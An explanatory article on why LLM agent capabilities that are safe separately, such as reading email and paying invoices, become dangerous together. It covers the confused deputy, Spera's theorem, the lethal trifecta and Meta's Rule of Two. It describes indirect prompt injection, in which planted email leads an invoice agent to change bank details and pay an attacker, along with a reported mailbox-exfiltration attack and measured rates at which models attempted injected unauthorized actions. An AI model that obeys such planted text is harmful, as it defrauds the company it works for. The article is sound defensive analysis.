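# Why LLM agent capabilities that are each safe become dangerous together

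## What is an agent that reads email and pays invoices?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Software companies now sell agents for routine office work, including handling suppliers' invoices. Such an agent must take in information from outside the company and act on the company's behalf. Each ability can be harmless on its own, since an agent that only reads email cannot spend money and a stranger has no way to reach an agent that only pays invoices its owner has approved. But if an agent does both, a stranger's email can steer it into making a payment nobody at the company wanted.

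### Models, tools and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it adds a likely next token to the end of the text it is given and repeats this until the answer is complete.

On its own, a model can only produce text. It can describe a bank transfer but cannot make one. Developers therefore give it tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as read a mailbox or queue a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the process. The developer supplies a description of each tool and its inputs, but the model never receives the code behind the tool. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the inputs filled in. Because the model "never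 runs anything on its own", software outside it picks up the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

Ordinary software makes the payment, and a developer can program it to reject certain requests. If nobody has done so, the software will run any well-formed request the model emits, whatever led the model to emit it.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools to act on other systems. Simon Willison (2025) defines it similarly in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writing that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the loop that Anthropic documents, the application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, and the application runs it and sends back the whole conversation so far with the result attached. This repeats until the model answers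 without calling a tool. The model's output in each round determines the next step, so the order of steps is not fixed in advance.

The model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next output, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, and the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. Because the application resends the accumulated conversation each round, an email the agent read in the first round is normally still in the context when the model writes a payment request several rounds later.

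Developers sometimes trim the context because models recall information less accurately as it grows. Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results, or replacing a long conversation with a summary that the model writes. These measures are meant to improve performance and are not reliable safeguards. The email is still in the model's context when it writes the summary, so the email can influence what the summary says.

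### Instructions and data in one stream

A context therefore mixes text from several authors with very different levels of authority. Developers mark these differences with roles. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, each message consists of a start marker, a header that gives the role, the content and an end marker. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. In one example from OpenAI's guide to the format, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The developer's instructions, the list of tools, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its request to a weather tool and the tool's reply all appear in sequence in a single string, which the model then continues.

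The roles also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. In OpenAI's format, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so an email fetched by a tool has the lowest priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model is meant to treat text in the tool role as outside content, which it should use but never obey.

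But the markers are tokens too, in the same stream as everything else. A model has to learn to respect the ranking, and it may learn to do so imperfectly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with an older one in databases. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type a command into a field on a web page and have the database execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model allows no such separation because, according to David C, it has no internal categories of "data" and "instruction", only the next token. He concludes that developers may never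 be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

In the email example in UT Austin's course deck *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, the user's request and the attacker's text are "the same kind of tokens" in one context.

An invoice agent has to act on the contents of emails, because that is where it gets the amount, the invoice number and the due date. Stopping emails from ever affecting what the agent does, as a way to solve this problem, would therefore defeat its purpose. Even an honest invoice is a request for money. The agent has to treat that request as information about what a vendor wants, to check against the company's own records, and not as an order, even though the same sentences can be read either way.

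### Indirect prompt injection

Anyone who knows the email address of a company's accounts department can write to it. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the agent's owner or user can write. Even an honest vendor's invoice is untrusted content, because a forged one could arrive by the same route.

An indirect prompt injection consists of instructions that someone places in content an agent will read, to make it do something its user did not ask for. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score job applications. A candidate without access to the system could include an instruction to approve the application in the application itself. If the model follows that instruction, it has treated data as a command.

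The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks by other people. They argued that an application which retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, giving whoever writes the text a way to control the model remotely. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service and on their own applications. They also distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text on a web page and waits for a model to retrieve it, from active delivery, for which their main example was email. This distinction matters for accounts departments because an attacker can email a chosen agent whose job is to read the message, rather than hope that the right agent visits a web page.

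OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks a person into giving something away. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, rather than crude attempts to override a prompt. Such attacks can be hard to recognize for an agent whose legitimate mail consists largely of plausible requests for payment.

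People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, often enough that Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, objected to the habit. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), separates jailbreaking from the indirect form of injection by asking who the attacker is and what that person controls. A jailbreak is an attack by the system's own user, who types to the model directly and tries to get around restrictions on its output, for example to obtain information that the developer has trained it to withhold. In an indirect prompt injection the attacker controls a resource, such as a document or a web page, that the model will take in while working for someone else. The user is then usually the victim. (There is also a direct form of prompt injection, in which the user overrides the application developer's instructions.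 It plays no part in the invoice case.)

Jailbreaks and unauthorized payment requests call for different defenses. In a jailbreak, the output itself breaks a rule, so a developer can train the model to refuse to produce that kind of output. An invoice agent pays suppliers all day, and a payment of a few thousand dollars breaks no such rule. The payment would be wrong if the request came from someone with no right to make it, and a model that refuses every dangerous question from users could still send the money.

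### One honest invoice

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a product close to an agent that reads email and pays invoices. It monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts their contents, identifies the vendor, and drafts an entry for the company's accounts. When the agent creates a record for a new vendor, the record stays blocked until a person releases it, and the overview notes that companies usually approve a vendor's bank account by calling the vendor's finance department. Microsoft also recommends using a mailbox that vendors cannot write to directly, so that an employee sees each invoice first. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* adds that the agent produces only drafts and never posts an invoice without human approval.

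Users can already skip one of these precautions, the email verification step, for faster processing, according to the Microsoft FAQ. Certain steps in the process are also due to become optional, according to the overview.

The example that serves from here on is an invented agent that goes further than Microsoft's. It works in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers, and nobody reviews its steps along the way. It has four tools:

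- **Read email** returns the messages in the department's mailbox.
- **Look up vendor** returns the company's record of a supplier, with the bank account on file and any open purchase orders. A purchase order is the company's own record of what it agreed to buy and at what price.
- **Change bank details** replaces the account on a vendor's record. The agent has this tool because suppliers do switch banks, and they announce it by email.
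- **Queue payment** adds a payment to the next batch that goes to the bank.

Reading email brings untrusted content into the agent's context. Changing bank details and queuing a payment are privileged actions, meaning they use authority that the sender of an email lacks.

Suppose a vendor has delivered goods against a purchase order for $12,000 and now sends its invoice. An honest run goes as follows.

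1. The context starts with the developer's instructions, which tell the agent to pay invoices that match an open purchase order, and with the descriptions of the four tools. A clerk then adds a request to process the new invoices. So far every word comes from someone who works for the company or built the agent for it.
2. The model emits a request to read email. The software fetches the vendor's message, and its full text enters the context: the invoice number, the purchase order number, the amount of $12,000, the vendor's bank account, and whatever else the vendor chose to write. This is the first text from outside.
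3. The model emits a request to look up the vendor, using the name in the email. The vendor's record enters the context and shows an open purchase order for $12,000 and a bank account that agrees with the one on the invoice.
4. Since the accounts agree, there is no reason to change the bank details, and that tool stays idle. The model emits a request to queue a payment of $12,000 to the account on file. A confirmation from the payment software enters the context.
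5. The model writes a short report for the clerk. It requests no further tool, and the loop ends.

The clerk typed one sentence, and the vendor got its money. But from the third step onward, the model generated every request from a context that included the vendor's text. This did no harm in this run because the vendor's text was only an invoice.

A dishonest sender's email would have reached the agent in the same way. The sender of an email has no authority over the company's money and cannot log in to the accounting system, but the agent that reads the email can edit a vendor's record and add a payment to the batch. If the message leads the model to request a privileged action, the software receives a valid request from an agent with permission to make it. The request doesn't show whether the clerk's words or the sender's prompted it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for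 a program that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

The clerk can reduce the risk a little by giving narrower instructions. OpenAI warns users against broad ones, such as telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed, because wide latitude makes it easier for planted text to mislead the model. "Process the new invoices" is narrower, but the agent must still learn from the email whom to pay and how much. David C advises designers to treat any tool that a model can call after reading outside text as if an attacker had direct access to it, and to judge the possible damage on that basis. For the invoice agent, that means assuming a stranger can replace the bank account on a vendor's record and then queue a payment to it.

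## Why can two safe capabilities be dangerous together?

The invoice agent is dangerous because a stranger's words and the power to move money meet in one context.

### Sources and sinks

To analyze attacks on ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a method from older security engineering that looks for sources and sinks. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the system. A sink is an action that does harm if an outsider influences it. An attacker needs both, so an engineer can list a system's sources and sinks and look for places where they connect. A sink can be an action the company wants the agent to perform routinely, such as queuing a payment.

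For the running example, the method gives these results:

| What the agent can do | Source | Sink | What a stranger's email can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | The mailbox | None | A false report to the clerk |
| Pay approved invoices | None | Payments | Nothing, because the email never reaches the model |
| Read email and pay | The mailbox | Payments and changes to bank details | A payment to an account the stranger chose |

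Whether the two harmless cases stay harmless depends on details that a list of tools can leave out. If a clerk trusts the mail reader's report and makes a payment because of it, a stranger's email can still lead to a payment, although the clerk has a chance to notice something odd. The paying agent is safe only while employees write everything it reads. If each approved invoice includes a description copied from the vendor's document, the agent has a source of outside text even without a mailbox.

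A mail reader may also have a sink that people overlook, such as the ability to contact an outside system. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, in which an email was written to make ChatGPT find an employee's name and address in the user's mailbox and submit them to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. The assistant had no power over money, but the attack needed only its ability to read mail and contact that system.

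In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace a value from source to sink by reading the code. Engineers can't do this with a language model, so it is safer to assume that data from any source in the context can reach any sink among the tools.

Companies let human clerks both read strangers' emails and pay bills. OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can grant refunds and who hears all day from customers, some of whom lie or make threats. The employer expects some of the lies and threats to work, and uses software to cap the refunds each customer can get. Combining a source and a sink in one job is therefore a reason to limit the job, but not in itself a reason to abolish it. Such limits work only if they block wrongful payments while allowing rightful ones, or at least keep the wrongful ones small.

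### Hardy's compiler

Source-sink analysis shows how a stranger can reach the money, but not why the payment software's own checks fail to stop the stranger. The usual explanation is the confused deputy, a term from Norman Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. The engineers had it write statistics on the use of language features to a file called STAT in the same directory, so they gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX.

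The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's license, which was valid, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Each of the compiler's abilities was safe without the other. Writing to a file the customer names is harmless if the compiler can write only where the customer can, and so is writing to SYSX if the compiler's own code always picks the file.

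Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not reject every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not reject everything in SYSX, because some people were authorized to write there. Rejecting BILL alone would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare's general rules for opening files had the same problem, since each new permission made some secure program insecure and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. When Hardy last wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

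The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. In Hardy's account, it became wrong when the engineers added the license, although nobody had changed the code. A company is in the same position if it runs a mail-summarizing agent for a year and then gives it a payment tool. The part that reads mail has not changed, but it passed its tests in a system that could not pay anyone.

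Hardy wrote that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". Some of its authority came from the customer who ran it, and some from the license. It was meant to use the customer's authority when writing debugging output, but it had no way to specify that to the operating system.

The engineers first added a command that let the compiler choose one authority before opening a file. Under the customer's authority, a request to open BILL would fail. But some applications turned out to need more than two authorities, and the system controlled access to other things besides files. Hardy preferred to replace file names with references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The customer hands the compiler a reference to the output file, and a customer with no right to BILL has no reference to hand over. (Hardy calls these references "capabilities", a much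 narrower use of the word than for the things an agent is able to do.)

### From the compiler to the invoice agent

The invoice agent also has authority from the company and takes requests from people who lack it. The payment software plays the part of Tymshare's operating system: it checks that the agent may pay, and the agent may. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reproduced the failure with LangChain, a framework for building agents. The test used a simulated merchant account and a fixed model output asking to replace the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code found a tool of that name and ran the request. Nothing in that default path checked whether the new account was one the merchant had approved. (Developers can add permission systems that do.)

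*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a formal definition of a confused deputy with four conditions:

1. The user lacks a certain privilege.
2. The deputy has it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, the deputy exercises the privilege.

If the sender of an email takes the user's place, the definition covers a fraudulent payment, but it also covers an honest one. An honest vendor has no authority over the company's money, but the agent does, and it pays because the vendor sent an invoice. The compiler's ordinary statistics also fit, since a customer who could not write to STAT caused a write to STAT by running the compiler. Both harmless cases fit because the definition leaves out whether somebody entitled to decide wanted the action. Tymshare's engineers wanted the statistics, and the company wants to pay for goods it ordered. Something has gone wrong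 only when the agent acts on the sender's word instead of the company's decision.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, limiting it to cases in which the agent's own authenticated user lacks permission for the action. An example is an employee with no access to the personnel database who asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets it. Hardy's customer fits this definition because he ran the compiler himself. A fraudulent invoice falls outside it because the user is the clerk, who may well be entitled to order payments, while the attacker is a third party whose text the agent reads as part of its task.

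This changes what the deputy is confused about. In the classic case, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), the deputy is confused about which principal it is serving, where a principal is a person or body on whose authority it acts. With a language model, the confusion is about what the principal intended. The invoice agent works for the clerk throughout, but it has to judge whether the clerk meant "process the new invoices" to include the payment requested in this email, and the email is part of the evidence it uses to judge.

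Hardy's first repair therefore fails for a language model. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model produces every tool request, whether it serves the user or a vendor, by the same computation over the same context. If it had to declare whose authority a payment used, it would do so after reading the vendor's email, which could influence the declaration. David C concludes that engineers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

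His conclusion holds for the model but not necessarily for the software around it, which could still use Hardy's references, for instance by giving the agent the means to pay only accounts the company has approved. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that applied this discipline from end to end, and no work on combining it with tasks that users state in ordinary language.

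Surapani and colleagues also describe a case in which no single agent both reads the inbox and makes payments. A user authorizes one agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a message requesting payment and passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its job was only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that an email prompted the call or that the user never asked for a payment. Dividing the tools between two agents adds little protection if one can forward a stranger's request to the other.

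### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves mathematically that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not.

The proof uses a capability hypergraph H = (V, R), where V is a finite set of capabilities and R is a set of rules. Each rule has the form S → T, where S and T are sets of capabilities that share no members. A rule fires when every capability in S is present, and then adds every capability in T.

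The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything a system can reach if it starts with A. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and that no rule can enlarge. To compute it:

- Start with C₀ = A.
- At each step, form Cᵢ₊₁ by adding to Cᵢ the result T of every rule whose conditions S all lie in Cᵢ.
- Stop when a step adds nothing. This takes at most as many steps as there are capabilities in V.

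The analyst also chooses a set F of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains no member of F.

The smallest version of the invoice agent involves reading untrusted email (r), queuing a payment (p), and a payment directed by an attacker (f), of which only f is forbidden. It has one rule, {r, p} → f, which means that r and p together make f possible.

- **Reading alone.** Start with {r}. The rule needs p, which is absent, so it does not fire. Hence cl({r}) = {r}, which is safe.
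- **Paying alone.** Start with {p}. The rule needs r, which is absent. Hence cl({p}) = {p}, which is also safe.
- **Both.** Start with {r, p}. The rule fires and adds f. Hence cl({r, p}) = {r, p, f}, which contains the forbidden element.

One such example is enough to prove the theorem, because the theorem asserts only that such pairs of sets exist.

An ordinary graph has an arrow from one capability to another whenever the first is enough to bring about the second. No arrangement of such arrows between r, p and f reproduces the three results. If {r, p} reaches f, some chain of arrows must lead to f from r or from p, which would make either reading or paying unsafe by itself. An engineer using this graph can only treat every mail reader as unsafe, treat every payment tool as unsafe, or leave the arrows out and miss the danger. A security review that approves tools one at a time has the same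 limitation. Spera grants that one can add an artificial node for "r and p together", but that node must require both inputs before it counts as reached, and the hypergraph adds exactly this requirement.

Adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, so any agent that has both r and p is unsafe under this rule, whatever other tools it has. Spera calls a set like {r, p} a minimal unsafe set, because removing either member makes it safe. Rules of thumb such as the "lethal trifecta" and the "Rule of Two" are attempts to name such sets in advance.

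### What the theorem takes for granted

Spera presents the application to AI agents as new, but not the mathematics of the counterexample. He notes that the same effect occurs in Horn clauses, a simple kind of if-then logic that researchers analyzed in the 1970s, and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that his framework is equivalent to a fragment of Datalog, a language for querying databases. In Datalog, the theorem reduces to a single rule, "if p₁ and p₂, then q". Spera has a commercial interest in the application to AI agents, because he works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a footnote to *Safety is Non-Compositional* states that a provisional patent covers the methods.

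The danger in the three-element example comes entirely from the rule {r, p} → f, which the analyst supplies. The right rule depends on the agent's design. If the payment tool can pay only the account on a vendor's record, a stranger who wants the money also needs the agent to change the bank details. If b is that ability, the rule becomes {r, b, p} → f, and {r, p} is safe. The set {r, b} is also safe under this rule, but employees pay vendors using the same records, so an employee could pay the stranger after the agent changes the bank details.

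The theorem shows only that testing the parts separately cannot establish that the whole is safe. It does not rule out a model that never follows instructions in an email. An agent built on such a model could read email and make payments without the rule ever applying. Spera therefore goes too far when he writes that better component design cannot fix the problem.

Real agents also follow the rule only some of the time. Mellafe Zuvic reports sandboxed tests of 27 models, with no real effects possible, in which injected text was meant to trigger an unauthorized action. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, and GPT-4o mini did so every time. The closure treats these two models alike because it records what can happen, not how often. Spera leaves rules that fire with some probability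 as an open problem. As a rough illustration, if each malicious email succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of n emails succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 emails with q at 1%.

The framework has trouble representing safeguards. Adding a capability never shrinks the closure, so adding an approval step to {r, p} as another capability cannot make the set safe. The analyst has to decide that approval works and then delete or rewrite the rule. The hypergraph also cannot show whether separating contexts helps, because an agent system that reads email in one context and pays from another still has both r and p.

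Software also can't simply block f, because f isn't a separate tool. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) models prompt injection as an attempt to add a rule that leads from what the agent already has to something forbidden. Its defense is a gate that checks what a tool call would do and ignores how the attacker phrased the request. This can work when the forbidden action has its own tool, such as one that exports customer accounts in bulk. But a fraudulent payment and an honest one go through the same tool. Spera adds that someone whose injected request meets the conditions for a safe call "is not attacking at all". That is false for the invoice agent, because a request for a fraudulent payment can meet those conditions.

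The main example in that paper, a telecom company's customer service system, also contradicts its own rules. The forbidden action is the bulk export, which becomes reachable once a system can read both billing history and payment records. Spera says the billing, service and payment agents are each safe alone, but the billing and payment agents are unsafe together. However, one of his rules gives access to billing history to any agent that can classify a customer's request, and another gives access to payment records to any agent that can also look up the customer. All three agents start with both abilities, so each can reach the export by itself. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which anyone can check by hand, but it shows how easily a person can lose track of a closure, even with only twelve capabilities and six rules.

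### How often safe parts combine badly

Spera's main empirical finding is that 42.6% of 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, contained at least one joint dependency, meaning a step that needs several earlier results at once. For example, in Spera's illustration of the framework, an agent books a flight only after finding a price and checking visa requirements. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. These were ordinary tasks with no attacker. The figure suggests that pairwise graphs describe agents' work poorly, but it does not measure how often combinations are dangerous. For ToolBench, Spera used an automated rule to detect the dependencies, and people checked it on only a tenth of the records.

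*Capability Safety as Datalog* makes the figures sound more alarming. Spera redescribes the 900 records as sessions in the telecom system and reports that in 38.2% of the sessions with joint dependencies, two safe sets combined to reach a forbidden state. In the original study, that percentage counted cases in which a simple planner started a step before all its inputs were ready, which is a scheduling error and involves no forbidden state.

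Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, measured something closer to the theorem in agents that revise their own memory, prompts, skills and tools as they gain experience. In one of their illustrations, a change to the prompt adds a person to an authorized group, and a change to the memory adds a bank account to those the group may use. The person gains access to that account only if both changes are made.

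For each pair of changes, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only pairs for which the first three runs were safe and neither change alone made the agent worse at its task. With both changes, the agent behaved unsafely in 22 of 157 pairs on banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench, and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. None of these runs involved an attacker. The results show that the effect occurs in running agents as well as in theory, but the rates range from 1.5% to 18% and come from a single model, Qwen3-32B, so they do not provide a general estimate.

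Zhang and colleagues then tested combinations of three changes and found 18 unsafe ones that testing every change alone and in pairs would have missed, because each change and each pair was safe.

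## Which combinations are dangerous, and how common are they?

Spera's method can show which capabilities an agent can reach, but only after someone has listed the harmful combinations. Few developers will do that for every agent they build, so security writers have proposed short checklists instead. The two best-known checklists produce different results for the invoice agent.

### The lethal trifecta

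Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three properties that are dangerous together:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data.

If an agent can access private data, read untrusted content, and send data externally, an attacker can trick it into leaking the private data by placing instructions in the untrusted content. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these capabilities.

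The third property, the ability to send data out, is easy to overlook because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. He reports that vendors have usually fixed products with all three properties by closing the outgoing channel. But people who assemble their own agents from several suppliers' tools have no vendor to do this.

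On the natural reading, the invoice agent passes because it has only two of the three properties. Strangers can write to its mailbox, and it can read the company's correspondence, vendor records and purchase orders. The third property is a channel that can carry data out of the company. None of the agent's four tools sends a message, and although a payment reaches an outside account, it mainly carries money.

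That verdict is reasonable for data theft but doesn't help against fraud, because a stranger who wants $12,000 doesn't need any information to leave the company. If the company gave the agent a tool for replying to vendors, the agent would have all three properties, and a stranger could try to obtain other vendors' bank details or prices. Removing the reply tool would end that danger but leave the payments as exposed as before. In a later post, *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) wrote that the one problem with the trifecta is that it covers only data theft, and that injected instructions can cause worse harm when an agent has tools.

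### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes its inspiration from the trifecta and from a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Meta's rule is meant to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
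- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a vendor's record. A new session begins with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously but under supervision, through either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

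The table applies both rules to the invoice agent and to the two single-purpose agents it combines.

| | Reads email only | Pays approved invoices only | Reads email and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted content | Yes | No | Yes |
| External communication | No | No | No |
| **Lethal trifecta** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
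| B: sensitive systems or private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: changes state or communicates | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Rule of Two** | Passes (AB) | Passes (BC) | Needs supervision (ABC) |

The verdicts on the combined agent differ because Meta added state changes to the third property. Queuing a payment and replacing a bank account both change state, even if no data leaves the company. The table also shows the pattern in Spera's theorem, in which two acceptable sets have an unacceptable union.

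A mailbox gives an agent both A and B, because it holds strangers' messages alongside the company's own. A practitioner commenting on Meta's post, in a piece also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, calls this the big problem, because it is unclear how anyone could separate the spam from the private mail. An agent with a real inbox therefore usually has the two properties the rule allows before it gets any tool for taking action.

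### Taking away one property

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's mail and sends replies. A spam message could make it collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to an attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this:

- **BC:** Email-Bot processes only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends.
- **AC:** it has no access to sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment.
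- **AB:** it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The invoice agent could likewise read only trusted vendors' mail, work on accounts that hold no real money, or have a person approve each payment. Any of these limits would make it much harder for the stranger to get a payment, but the agent would also do less of the work the company wanted from it.

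In the AB version, Email-Bot can still send mail, but it counts as lacking C because Meta has restricted where the mail can go. The practitioner welcomes this as an alternative to removing a tool altogether. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent that could pay only the accounts on file would lack C. But the invented invoice agent can also change the accounts on file, so a developer who restricted only its payment tool would be wrong to classify it as AB.

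The BC version has a weakness too, since anyone who takes over a trusted vendor's mailbox can send mail that the agent will accept.

An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts as AC and browses the internet, then makes a one-way switch, losing the ability to communicate and gaining access to internal systems. After that, its context may hold both an attacker's text and the company's secrets, but it can't send the secrets out. An invoice agent that followed this pattern would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened an email. A new session could make the payment, but if the first session simply forwarded the email's request to it, the outcome would be the same as in the two-agent case that Surapani and colleagues described.

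Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. The rule does not address an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection, such as false statements in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also acknowledges that the rule is poorly suited to some sought-after uses, such as background processes where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

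### Willison's objection

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two in November 2025, then added an objection to the same post. Meta's diagram had three overlapping circles, and each overlap between two of them was marked "safe". Willison argued that combining A and C is not safe, because an agent that reads untrustworthy text (A) and can change state (C) may do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He also recognized that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

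According to Willison, Meta's team replaced "safe" with "lower risk" on the diagram's overlaps, and he updated the screenshot in his post to match. The three properties stayed the same.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, also replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B, such as one confined to a sandbox, may freely write to and communicate with only those systems that do not matter to its user's security.

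Suppose a smaller invoice agent can only read a mailbox of invoices and queue payments, with no access to vendor records. A developer who takes B to mean confidential data might classify it as AC and let it run unsupervised. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the payment queue is itself a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. Ayzenberg gets the right answer this way, but he also concedes most of Willison's point. If every state change that matters involves a sensitive system, then an agent with C also has B whenever its action could do real harm to the user, and the rule reduces to the source-and-sink test, in which two properties are enough to cause harm. *Lethal Trifecta*, a set of notes on agent security, reports that Andrew Bullen of the payments company Stripe introduced the term "lethal bifecta" in March 2026 for the write-side counterpart of the trifecta.

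### Counting tools

Several writers say that agents with all three properties are normal, though these are informed impressions rather than counts. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) calls the trifecta "basically the point of AI agents". McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that agents in businesses often have all three properties.

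In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted tools rather than agents. They examined servers that each supply one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. They looked for three abilities that closely match the trifecta: fetching text from outside sources, reading private data, and sending data out. A language model classified the tools from their descriptions, three people checked its classifications, and the researchers then ran the suspect tools to see what they could do.

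Of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, 1,062 had at least one of the three abilities, and only 19 had more than one. 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one such tool, but only 2 supplied all three abilities. Most users would therefore get the trifecta by installing several servers together, and reviewing each server separately would not reveal it.

These counts are probably low. Based on their descriptions alone, 5,666 tools seemed risky, but about 30% of the servers required access tokens that were hard to obtain, and others did not run reliably. Zhao and colleagues also did not count the ability to move money, because they were studying data theft, although 85 of the servers dealt with blockchains or financial systems.

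### SkillReact's count of risky pairs

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, counted combinations directly, using a measurement framework they call SkillReact. They studied skills, which are add-ons that users install to extend an agent. A skill typically consists of a plain-language description, scripts that the agent can run, and supporting files (*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, 2026). The agent's model reads the description to decide when to use the skill. ClawHub, a public registry of skills, scans them for malicious content and labels the ones that pass "Clean". Each label describes a single skill, but an agent can use all of its installed skills in one session.

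Wang and colleagues downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub. A scanner searched each skill's code and description for signs of eight capabilities:

- reading files
- writing files
- sending data over a network
- receiving network connections
- reading environment variables, which are settings that often include secrets
- starting other programs
- using credentials
- collecting information about the system

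They also defined ten forbidden patterns, each a set of two or three capabilities. The pattern for data theft, for example, consists of reading files and sending data over a network.

The scanner found a forbidden pattern within 869 of the skills. The other 651 passed, which left 211,575 possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers combined the two skills' capabilities and checked for forbidden patterns again. They found at least one in 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

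Wang and colleagues built the scanner to miss as little as possible and accepted many false alarms, so they did not treat this figure as the share of pairs that are really risky. The scanner responded to words in a description as well as to working code, and even a web address could count as a sign of network access. A language model independently labeled the capabilities of 50 skills, and its labels for reading files agreed with the scanner's barely more often than chance. This weak agreement matters because the data-theft pattern, which depends on reading files, appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs.

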